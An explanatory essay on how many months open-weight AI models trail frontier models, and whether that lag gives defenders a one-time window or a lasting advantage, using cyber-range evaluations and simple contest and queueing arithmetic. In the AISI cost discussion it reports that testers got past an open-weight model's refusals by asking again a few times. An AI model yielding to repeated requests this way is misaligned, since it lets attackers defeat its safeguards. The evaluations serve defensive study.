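# The lag between frontier and widely available AI: a one-time window or a standing advantage for defenders

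## What is the lag, and what are the two readings of it?

The lag between frontier and widely available AI is the time between a capability's first appearance in one of the world's most capable AI models and its arrival in models that anyone can obtain. Most estimates from 2026 put it at four to seven months. The lag matters because many capabilities are as useful to attackers as to everyone else. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser and write code to exploit it can help the browser's maker fix the flaw, but it can also help a criminal break into computers that run the browser.

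A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually keep the parameters private. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, ban users and withdraw the model.

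An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital can run it without sending data to an outside firm, researchers can study its internals, and no supplier can change it or switch it off. For the same reasons, nobody can recall it, and a user can train away its refusals, pass on copies and run it without monitoring. In practice, a capability usually becomes widely available on the day someone releases an open-weight model that has it.

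How much a few months' lead matters depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given each side's resources. A defender can hold off an attacker whose tools are equal or even better if the balance favors defense, but may lose even with much better tools if it favors offense.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a small economic model of how capabilities spread. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on compute, the computing power used to train an AI model. The hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the algorithms determine how much performance, p, those operations produce. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test. Performance is therefore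 a function of investment, p = f(i).

The function f rises over time because chips do more computation per dollar each year and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. A fixed i therefore buys a higher p next year than it does now. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A rising f has two effects, both from the same shift of the curve. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect because it lets more and more people train a model of that standard. The performance that a given investment buys also rises. This is the performance effect, and the richest developer benefits from it along with everyone else.

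To see how the two effects combine, they imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes a certain level, and three kinds of actor. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a mid-sized company, spends a good deal but does not try to lead. An individual or small research group can afford very little. Each actor's spending stays fixed, and only f changes.

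| Date | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | below X | below X | below X |
| t = 1 | reaches X | below X | below X |
| t = 2 | above X | reaches X | below X |
| t = 3 | far above X | above X | reaches X |

The table shows a window closing for Capability X, which one kind of actor has at t = 1 and everybody has by t = 3. The large investor can't prevent this through anything it does with its own model, because the others train their own. But the large investor is also ahead of the other two at every date after the start. Heim and Pilz illustrate this with a second threshold in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. By the time the secondary actor reaches dangerous capability X, the large investor has already reached Y, which is more dangerous. The access effect suggests a window and the performance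 effect suggests a lasting lead, and both follow from the same rising curve.

Some algebra that is not in the paper makes this exact. Suppose efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, so that a dollar next year achieves what g dollars achieve today, and the leader spends k times as much as the follower. The follower then reaches any given level of performance log k / log g years after the leader. This lag does not depend on the level or the date, so the follower gets every capability but always stays the same number of years behind.

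Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these rates give a g of roughly 3.6. The simple model then predicts that a developer who spends a tenth of what the leader spends will trail by about 22 months. The image-recognition rate may not carry over to language models, but 22 months is far longer than the four to seven that testers now measure.

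Part of the explanation lies in three simplifying assumptions that the paper later drops. The first is that investment stays constant, but the leaders have raised theirs quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The second is that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, but leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. Dropping either assumption makes the leaders' advantage larger, so neither can explain a short lag.

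The simple model's third assumption, that actors can use only what they train themselves, does more to explain it. Once a well-funded developer publishes its weights, the individual no longer has to wait until t = 3. He gets Capability X on the same day as the secondary actor, or as the large investor if the large investor is the one publishing. The lag that matters for misuse is therefore how far the most capable developer willing to release its weights trails the leading companies, and it hardly depends on the attacker's budget.

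An attacker's budget still affects where he can run the model. The best open-weight models need far more computing hardware than a home computer has, so most users rent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An attacker who wants to use only his own machines waits somewhat longer than one who rents.

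### The two readings

On the one-time window reading, the lag is the time society has to protect itself against one new capability before that capability becomes widely available. Protections put in place after that come too late for the first attacks.

On the standing advantage reading, defenders stay ahead indefinitely because they always have newer models than attackers. By the time attackers get a capability, defenders are using better models, which limits the harm it can do.

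Heim and Pilz call the first reading a "critical period" before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce a capability, and the policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Heim and Pilz also give the standard example of the second reading, which is that security tools running on advanced models could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They hold both views, which are consistent under their model. They advise governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous capabilities are widely available, and in the same essay they expect the largest investors to stay at the frontier.

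The disagreement is about what an attacker needs to succeed. If he only needs to reach a fixed level of skill, then getting Capability X is what matters, even if someone else already has Y. If he needs to outdo a defender who has been using Y for months, X may help him very little. Pilz and colleagues think the answer varies by field. They are fairly hopeful about software but much less so about biology, where they suggest that even a very capable model for predicting protein behavior might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The lead could also shrink, for example where the leaders' performance nears a ceiling.

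### How long the lag is in 2026

The most detailed measurement of the lag concerns cyber capabilities, the skills involved in breaking into computer systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public analysis of the question, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used two methods to compare two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It chose these two because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

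One method measures the lag with 70 short, separate tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption. A technically minded novice could manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest eight normally require someone with more than ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. By this method, the lag is four to five months.

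The other method tests whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. AISI builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and measures how many steps of an attack the model completes unaided. The main range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The strongest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from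 just four months ago*.

Using both methods, AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. It had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. That earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders have less evidence for judging how much the gap has narrowed.

The open-weight models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could afford more than forty attempts at such a task with V4-Pro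 for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts make up for a good deal of unreliability, though they don't help with a step the model cannot do at all. Built-in safeguards were only a minor obstacle. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when analyzing compiled programs, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them, and because when a run stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also cautions that the ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so a determined attacker might get somewhat more out of them than it did.

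The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag. But it found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed within weeks. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models. It still finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports, and Moonshot has since released the weights.

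Epoch AI's later estimate of the lag for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Its latest estimate for general AI capability is lower, with an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, compared with the three months it reported in October 2025.

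Some of the spread comes from what each test contains. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the cyber index combined about fifteen sets of tests as of June, most of which measure how well a model can write working attack code for a known flaw. AISI's short tasks cover more kinds of skill. Several of the sets in the index are AISI's own tasks and ranges, so the two cyber estimates are not fully independent, and their rough agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

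The date of measurement also matters because frontier cyber capabilities jumped in the spring. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which selected organizations received in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing attack code, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before that jump, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat it. A lag in months shows how old the matched model is, but may not reflect how much the frontier has improved since. If the jump proves hard to copy, the lag in months will grow too.

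The general estimate depends heavily on the rule for deciding that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these. This lenient test gives a lag of four months, which grows to six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the other model's.

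The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The difference between a general lag of four months and a cyber lag of six to seven may therefore be due more to the rule used to measure the lag than to anything special about hacking. CAISI finds the opposite order for GLM-5.2, with overall capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and cyber capabilities only four months behind.

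All the general figures may also underestimate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. If a company has a capability for two months before releasing it, the true lag is two months longer than a comparison of release dates shows.

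The evidence that the lag is shrinking is less clear than AISI's headline suggests. AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's general figures rose slightly, from three months and about 7 points to four months and 8 points. For now, four to seven months is a reasonable working range for cyber, and the upper half seems the safer guess. A defender who receives a new capability on the day of its release therefore has around half a year before attackers can run something similar unsupervised. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the defender can turn access into working protection.

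## When is a one-time window enough?

A one-time window is enough if society finishes protecting itself before attackers get the new capability, and if the protection still works once attackers' models improve. Both conditions can fail, but the window may still be the best option because keeping the capability away from attackers permanently looks unworkable.

### Why a dangerous capability spreads

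In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees with her opponents that advanced models could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that no one can yet reliably stop them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang concluded that governments must keep such models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks a serious attempt at this would fail and would also restrict a lot of harmless activity.

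She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. A government has a frontier target if it wants to know how fast AI is advancing, or to limit how many countries can build the largest computing clusters. It can concentrate on a few projects, because the frontier stays expensive.

A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on the US power grid. The access effect makes that level cheaper to reach every year. Toner puts terrorist misuse in this category because the attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack.

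Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium, and enrichment takes specialized plants that inspectors can watch. She imagines a world where bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. The resources needed for a given AI capability are shrinking in this way.

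Recent tests fit her argument. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tracks one fixed capability, solving at least one of the long hacking tasks in a test called CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero. Closed frontier models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did the same that summer. Kimi K3 was still behind the frontier, because the strongest closed models were much more reliable over a whole operation.

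In June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies, too, no longer believe anyone can limit AI cyber capabilities to benign users. The policy dispute continues, but even a government that favors nonproliferation needs a plan for capabilities that spread anyway.

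### The adaptation buffer

Toner's plan is to use the adaptation buffer, which is the time between when people can clearly forecast a capability and when it is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the lag because a clear forecast may come before any frontier model has the capability.

The forecast has to be specific. Toner said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a vague fear of bioweapons is not enough. Her example of a clear forecast is AI that helps novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with this, so Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She treats AI that helps experts design more sophisticated threats as a separate problem, which often involves different AI tools.

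Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by making it start earlier. Toner praises the uplift trials that leading companies have begun to run, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Delaying wide availability also lengthens the buffer, by making it end later. She supports modest delays, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private.

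The developer of an open-weight model can also create a delay. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organization, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct.

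The framework also ties the decision to release a model to how much harm society can absorb at the time. A model too dangerous to release this year may be acceptable next year if defenses have improved. A developer that followed this rule strictly would hold back a model's weights until society had adapted. But every developer with a comparable model would have to wait too, because the first to publish its weights would end the buffer for everyone.

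### What society can do in the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, taking its existence and spread as given. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defense and remedy.

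Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage from an attempt that succeeds. The table shows how these apply to spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personalized message to trick an employee into giving him access, and to two larger threats that Bernardi and colleagues discuss.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
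|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Hide staff names and contact details | Train staff; let very few people open sensitive files | Plant false documents among the real ones |
| Attack on critical infrastructure | Agree across borders to trace and prosecute attackers | Find and patch flaws; share information about attacks | Install backup power in hospitals; rehearse restarting the grid |
| Faked media in an election | Make interference a crime; check that account holders are human | Record where photos and videos come from; warn the public | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the vote again |

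Many of these measures need no AI, and few need a frontier model. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner complained that discussions of AI misuse dwell too much on whether the technology favors attack or defense. Police work against terrorist groups, better monitoring of wastewater for disease and more test kits would all help. When a defense does use AI, she thinks the hard part is often turning it into a product that the staff of a water plant can use. Defenders with early access to a frontier model would still have to do most of that work.

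Society may have no good way to adapt to some threats. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, said this is why many people resist her approach, particularly in biology. If amateurs could easily make new pandemics, he argued, fighting each one might cost so much that prevention would be the only real option. He knew of one plan that might make society resilient to such attacks, but said it would be very difficult and might not work.

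Toner replied that nonproliferation would still fail, because the models will spread anyway. That is a fair reason to put effort elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the effort will succeed.

She also thinks people overstate how inevitable severe attacks are. Others had told her how easy it would be to poison a town's water just after treatment, or to build a bomb from things on sale beyond airport security, but as far as she knew nobody had done either. So an available method does not always lead to an attack. However, she gives only two examples, and someone may yet use such methods if AI puts them within reach of many more people.

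### How long is long enough

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Toner or Bernardi, shows when the buffer is long enough. Let W be the warning, meaning the time between a clear forecast and the capability's first appearance in a frontier model. Let L be the lag, and let A be the time that adaptation takes from start to finish. If work begins as soon as the warning arrives, the protection is ready after A months. The capability appears in a frontier model after W months and becomes widely available after W + L. Society is therefore ready in time if

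A ≤ W + L.

If the warning is three months, the lag is six and adaptation takes twelve, attackers get the capability after nine months, three months before society has adapted. A six-month lag is within the range testers have measured for cyber capabilities, but twelve months for adaptation may be optimistic. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the Bernardi paper, uses the example of cars, which spread throughout the twentieth century. Road deaths began to fall only around 1970, after changes such as seatbelts, speed limits and a new attitude to drunk driving.

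Three more months of warning, a nine-month lag, or a nine-month adaptation would close the gap in this example. None of these is easy to get. A recent forecast by AISI shows how little warning even specialists may have. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was meant to be its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Two of OpenAI's models broke in before the year ended. Anyone who had planned around that forecast would have had no warning, and without warning the society in the example would have been six months late.

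The lag can also disappear. Toner worries that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers could apply it to copies they had downloaded long before, so they might gain the new capability as soon as defenders did. Defenders would have time to prepare only if someone had forecast the change.

Adaptation time includes any delay before work starts, and it lasts until the slowest organization that matters has finished. For this reason, Toner expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI eventually favors defenders. A teenager can use a new model for an attack soon after its release, while thousands of US infrastructure operators have to work through old code and complicated rules about what they can update and when. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April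 2026, new models have found more flaws, and found them faster, but organizations have not sped up their fixes to match.

Attackers also have delays, which can be added to the right-hand side of the condition. If they need two months to put a new model to use, society in the original example is only one month late.

The damage from finishing a protection late depends on the type of harm. For a common crime such as phishing, a three-month delay means roughly three months of extra losses. For a rare catastrophe, it means a period of added risk. If attackers with the capability would cause one disaster every ten years on average, the chance of one during three unprotected months is about 2.5%. Finishing late is still much better than not finishing, so it makes sense to keep working on protections that will miss the deadline.

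### The protection also has to last

Meeting the deadline is not enough if the next generation of models can defeat the protection. The Zero Energy network shows how this can happen. It had separate domains for office work, administration and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no route planted for an attacker to find.

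AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. The typical successful run took about 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company with a similar network would have needed stronger defenses before attackers got a model as good as Astra, even though testing against GPT-5.6 Sol might reasonably have led it to think its work was done.

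The test does not show that Astra could break into any well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reservations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI security team was responding to intrusions, and some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

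An alert security team might well have stopped the attack. But most of these weaknesses were presumably also present when GPT-5.6 Sol tried and failed. The contrast between the models is therefore better evidence than Astra's success alone that a defense can hold against one generation and fail against the next.

A defense built to withstand a certain level of AI capability lasts until attackers' models pass that level, and then society has to adapt again to the same threat. A one-time window is enough only if attackers will never reach that level, or if the protection does not depend on their skill. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works regardless of how an attacker took down the grid.

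### When the windows overlap

The arithmetic so far covers one capability at a time, but AI keeps producing new ones. Each is forecast, reaches the frontier and becomes widely available on its own schedule, so each opens its own window. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026), a proposal for governing open-weight models, describes the current stage of open-weight development as a single "narrow window" in which societies can still prepare deliberately. That makes sense as advice to start early, but it doesn't account for how much work later capabilities will bring.

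New windows may open often. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, down from eight. A doubling on a test doesn't necessarily mean a new kind of threat, so four months is only a rough guide to how often windows open.

Suppose a new window opens every four months and each adaptation takes twelve. When the first adaptation finishes, two others are under way and a fourth is about to start, so society is always working on three at once. By Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each takes. Here, a quarter of a job per month times twelve months is three.

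If society can handle only two capabilities at a time, a queue forms and the wait grows with each new one. The table uses the earlier figures of three months' warning and a six-month lag, so attackers get each capability nine months after its warning. All dates are in months from the first warning.

| Capability | Warning arrives | Work starts | Work ends | Attackers get it | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
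| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 6 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 29 | 11 |

Three teams would remove the queue, but each adaptation would still finish three months after attackers got the capability. Since attackers get a new capability every four months, society would be unprotected against the newest one for three months out of every four. Toner hopes that people will think of a transition period instead of a permanent state of danger, but with these numbers a new transition would begin only a month after the last one ended.

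If the average time to adapt fell from twelve months to eight, society would finish each adaptation a month before attackers got the capability, and two teams could do the work of three. Measures that work against several threats could provide some of that time saving. For example, a city that has rehearsed restarting its power grid is already partly prepared for the next capability that threatens the grid.

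A series of windows therefore requires a permanent capacity to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity resilience, which they describe as society's ability to keep identifying and assessing risks, choosing responses, and putting those responses in place and measuring whether they work. They expect the last step to be difficult even when some people understand the danger well, because it takes wide awareness, well-funded and skilled institutions, and often cooperation between countries. Society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

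Existing cybersecurity capacity is already under pressure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", people's name for a rush of critical software flaws that became public that month. Lambert cites a report that emergency response teams were strained, which he takes as a sign of the system working, and he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. He also thinks more people and money are going into repairs, which would mean that capacity is growing along with the amount of work.

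Toner doubts that her approach would work if AI advanced very fast. She imagines several new kinds of misuse arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and perhaps AI systems that people can no longer control. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." One reason to share her doubt is that the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all these problems at once.

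### How a series of windows differs from a standing advantage

Adapting to one capability after another is like relying on a standing advantage in that the work never ends and society needs a lead each time. Without warning or a lag, it has no time to prepare before attackers get the next capability.

With a standing advantage, defenders need better models than attackers for as long as the threat lasts, while in a series of windows they need the lead only until each protection is in place. Durable protections keep working even after attackers have equally good models, so they accumulate from one window to the next.

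Toner thinks using newer models to defend against older ones can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as another use of the adaptation buffer.

If open-weight models caught up with the frontier, a society that relied on having better models would lose its protection against every capability at once. With the figures above and enough teams, a society that had built durable protections would be exposed only to the three capabilities it was still working on, and to each new one until it had adapted.

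## When does a lead in AI keep defenders ahead?

A lead in AI keeps defenders ahead only when the side with the better model usually wins and defenders use their better models wherever a successful attack would do serious harm.

Toner reports the case for a standing advantage in a footnote. People had told her that the frontier is what matters for misuse after all, because whoever has the most advanced AI can defend against anything less advanced. For example, defenders with GPT-6 would stop hackers with GPT-5, and scientists with Claude 5 would develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4.

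Pilz and colleagues likewise suggest that the companies that spend most on computing power could use their lead to offer tools that automatically detect and respond to cyberattacks, or that spot disinformation. They think this might work even near a performance ceiling, where newer models are hardly better than older ones, because a rich defender could still run more copies of its model than an attacker, or run them faster.

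For a lead to protect society indefinitely, five conditions have to hold:

- The lead persists. It would shrink if open-weight developers caught up or if frontier models stopped improving.
- Relative capability decides the outcome. Attackers with a weaker model than the defenders' must usually fail, however capable their model is in absolute terms.
- Defenders deploy each new model in time. Their lead in practice is shorter than the lag if they are slow to turn access into protection.
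- Defenders cover every important target.
- The leading models stay under defenders' control. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might steal a model's parameters, which would give them the defenders' own model.

The condition about relative capability matters most for deciding whether the lag gives defenders a one-time window or a standing advantage. If it isn't met, defenders could be unsafe even if they meet the other four conditions.

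### Contest harms and threshold harms

A contest harm is one whose likelihood depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the defender. Suppose a criminal uses AI to move through a bank's network while the bank's security team uses AI to look for intruders. If the bank gets a better model and the criminal doesn't, he is more likely to fail.

A threshold harm becomes possible once the attacker reaches a fixed level of capability, however capable the defender is. Suppose a water plant runs software that nobody has updated for years. A criminal needs a model that can write a working attack on that software. Once he has one, he can attack the plant even if a security company elsewhere has a model ten times better.

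Pilz and colleagues describe an extreme kind of zero-sum competition, in which all the value comes from doing better than an opponent. In automated trading, for example, a slightly faster trader can take profits that a slower one misses. They suggest that leaders in such fields may keep dominating with only a marginal advantage. They were writing about business, but a security contest that worked this way would greatly favor defenders with a small lead.

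At the opposite extreme, a model that is better in every way may bring no benefit if a worse one is good enough for the task, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He adds that a smarter model can lose to a faster one in a race, and to a cheaper one if the contest depends on the number of attempts. The low price of some open-weight models could therefore make up for part of their lag.

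Many attacks combine both kinds of harm. An attacker with enough skill can write malicious software on their own computer, but whether they stay hidden in a monitored network depends on how their skill compares with the defenders'. A lead in AI therefore helps defenders detect the intruder, but it doesn't help them prevent the software from being written.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Economists often model a contest with a formula called a contest success function. A common version is

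attacker's chance of success = a^m / (a^m + d^m).

Here a is the attacker's strength and d is the defender's. The exponent m determines how much a difference in strength affects the result. If m is 0, each side wins half the time whatever its strength. If m is 1, a defender who is twice as strong as the attacker wins two contests out of three. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

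Suppose the lag is six months and strength doubles every four months. That doubling time is the British government's estimate for AI cyber capabilities. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the defender is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as strong as the attacker. With m = 1, the attacker's chance of success in a single attempt is 1 / (1 + 2.8), or 26%, roughly half the 50% chance he would have against an equal defender.

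Most attackers can try again, however. If each attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.74^10). Without the lead, that figure would be 99.9%, so the lead helps very little when a defender has to keep every attack out.

A higher m changes the picture considerably, as the table shows for the same six-month lead.

| m | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
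|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 11% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 14% | 79% |

If L is the lag and T is the time in which strength doubles, the attacker's chance in one attempt is 1 / (1 + 2^(mL/T)). This doesn't depend on the date, so the odds stay the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, and the defenders' advantage would be a standing one. Doubling m helps the defender as much as doubling the lag. To keep the chance of a breach in ten attempts down to 5%, defenders would need a lead of about 30 months with m = 1, but less than eight months with m = 4. The measured lag of four to seven months is close to enough with m = 4 but far too short with m = 1.

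Nobody seems to have measured m for AI-assisted hacking. A model that does twice as well on a test of hacking skill also may not be twice as strong against a live opponent. The formula assumes a neutral offense-defense balance, since it gives equal sides equal odds. Multiplying d^m by a constant removes that assumption, and the constant is above 1 if the situation favors defense. With a constant of 10, the 26% falls to 3%, and with a constant of 0.1 it rises to 78%. The balance may also shift as both sides invest more.

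The calculation also counts the full six months as the lead. If defenders take four months to start using a new model and attackers use theirs immediately, the effective lead is two months and the 26% rises to 41%.

The 95% figure depends on the ten attempts being independent. If the attacker repeats one trick ten times, the attempts will mostly succeed or fail together, and his overall chance stays close to 26%.

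For a threshold harm, the attacker's chance of success is zero until the attacker's strength a reaches some fixed level, and constant after that. The formula doesn't include the defender's strength d, so the lead affects only when attackers reach that level. Defenders can use the months before then to fix the weakness, but in that case the lead is a one-time window.

### Does a better model find everything a worse one finds?

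The contest function represents strength as a single number, which can hide important differences in what each side finds. Lohn imagines a strong defending model that finds and deals with a million likely flaws or methods of attack, while a weaker attacking model finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker may have a way in.

The chance that an attacker has a flaw the defender hasn't dealt with depends on how much their findings overlap. Suppose each side finds flaws at random from the same large pool, and the attacker finds a thousand. If the defender has dealt with 99% of the pool, the attacker almost certainly has at least one flaw that still works, since the chance of having none is 0.99^1000. At 99.9%, the attacker's chance of having one is still 63%. The defender has to reach 99.99% to bring it down to about 10%.

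Lohn also considers the case in which the stronger model finds everything the weaker one finds, and more. An attacker with the weaker model then has no flaws left to exploit and needs a model at least as good as the defender's. Reality is probably between these cases. Similar models are likely to notice many of the same flaws, but two searches of a large program rarely cover exactly the same code.

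Defenders have two further advantages. First, an attack may need to exploit several flaws, and every failed attempt can reveal the attacker's methods. Second, defenders can run the largest model they can afford on their own network. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a larger one elsewhere, and Lohn notes that either may give the intruder away. Inside a network, the gap between the two sides' models may therefore be wider than the lag alone would make it. This second advantage disappears when attackers can work entirely on their own computers, for instance when they search published source code for flaws.

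### How layers of defense multiply a lead

Organizations rarely rely on one defense. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software, restricted permissions and a system that flags unusual behavior. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) worked out how such layers hold up against large numbers of attacks.

In his simplest case, an attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. Each of n layers fails with probability p, so one attack gets through all of them with probability p^n. The probability P that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is

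P = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

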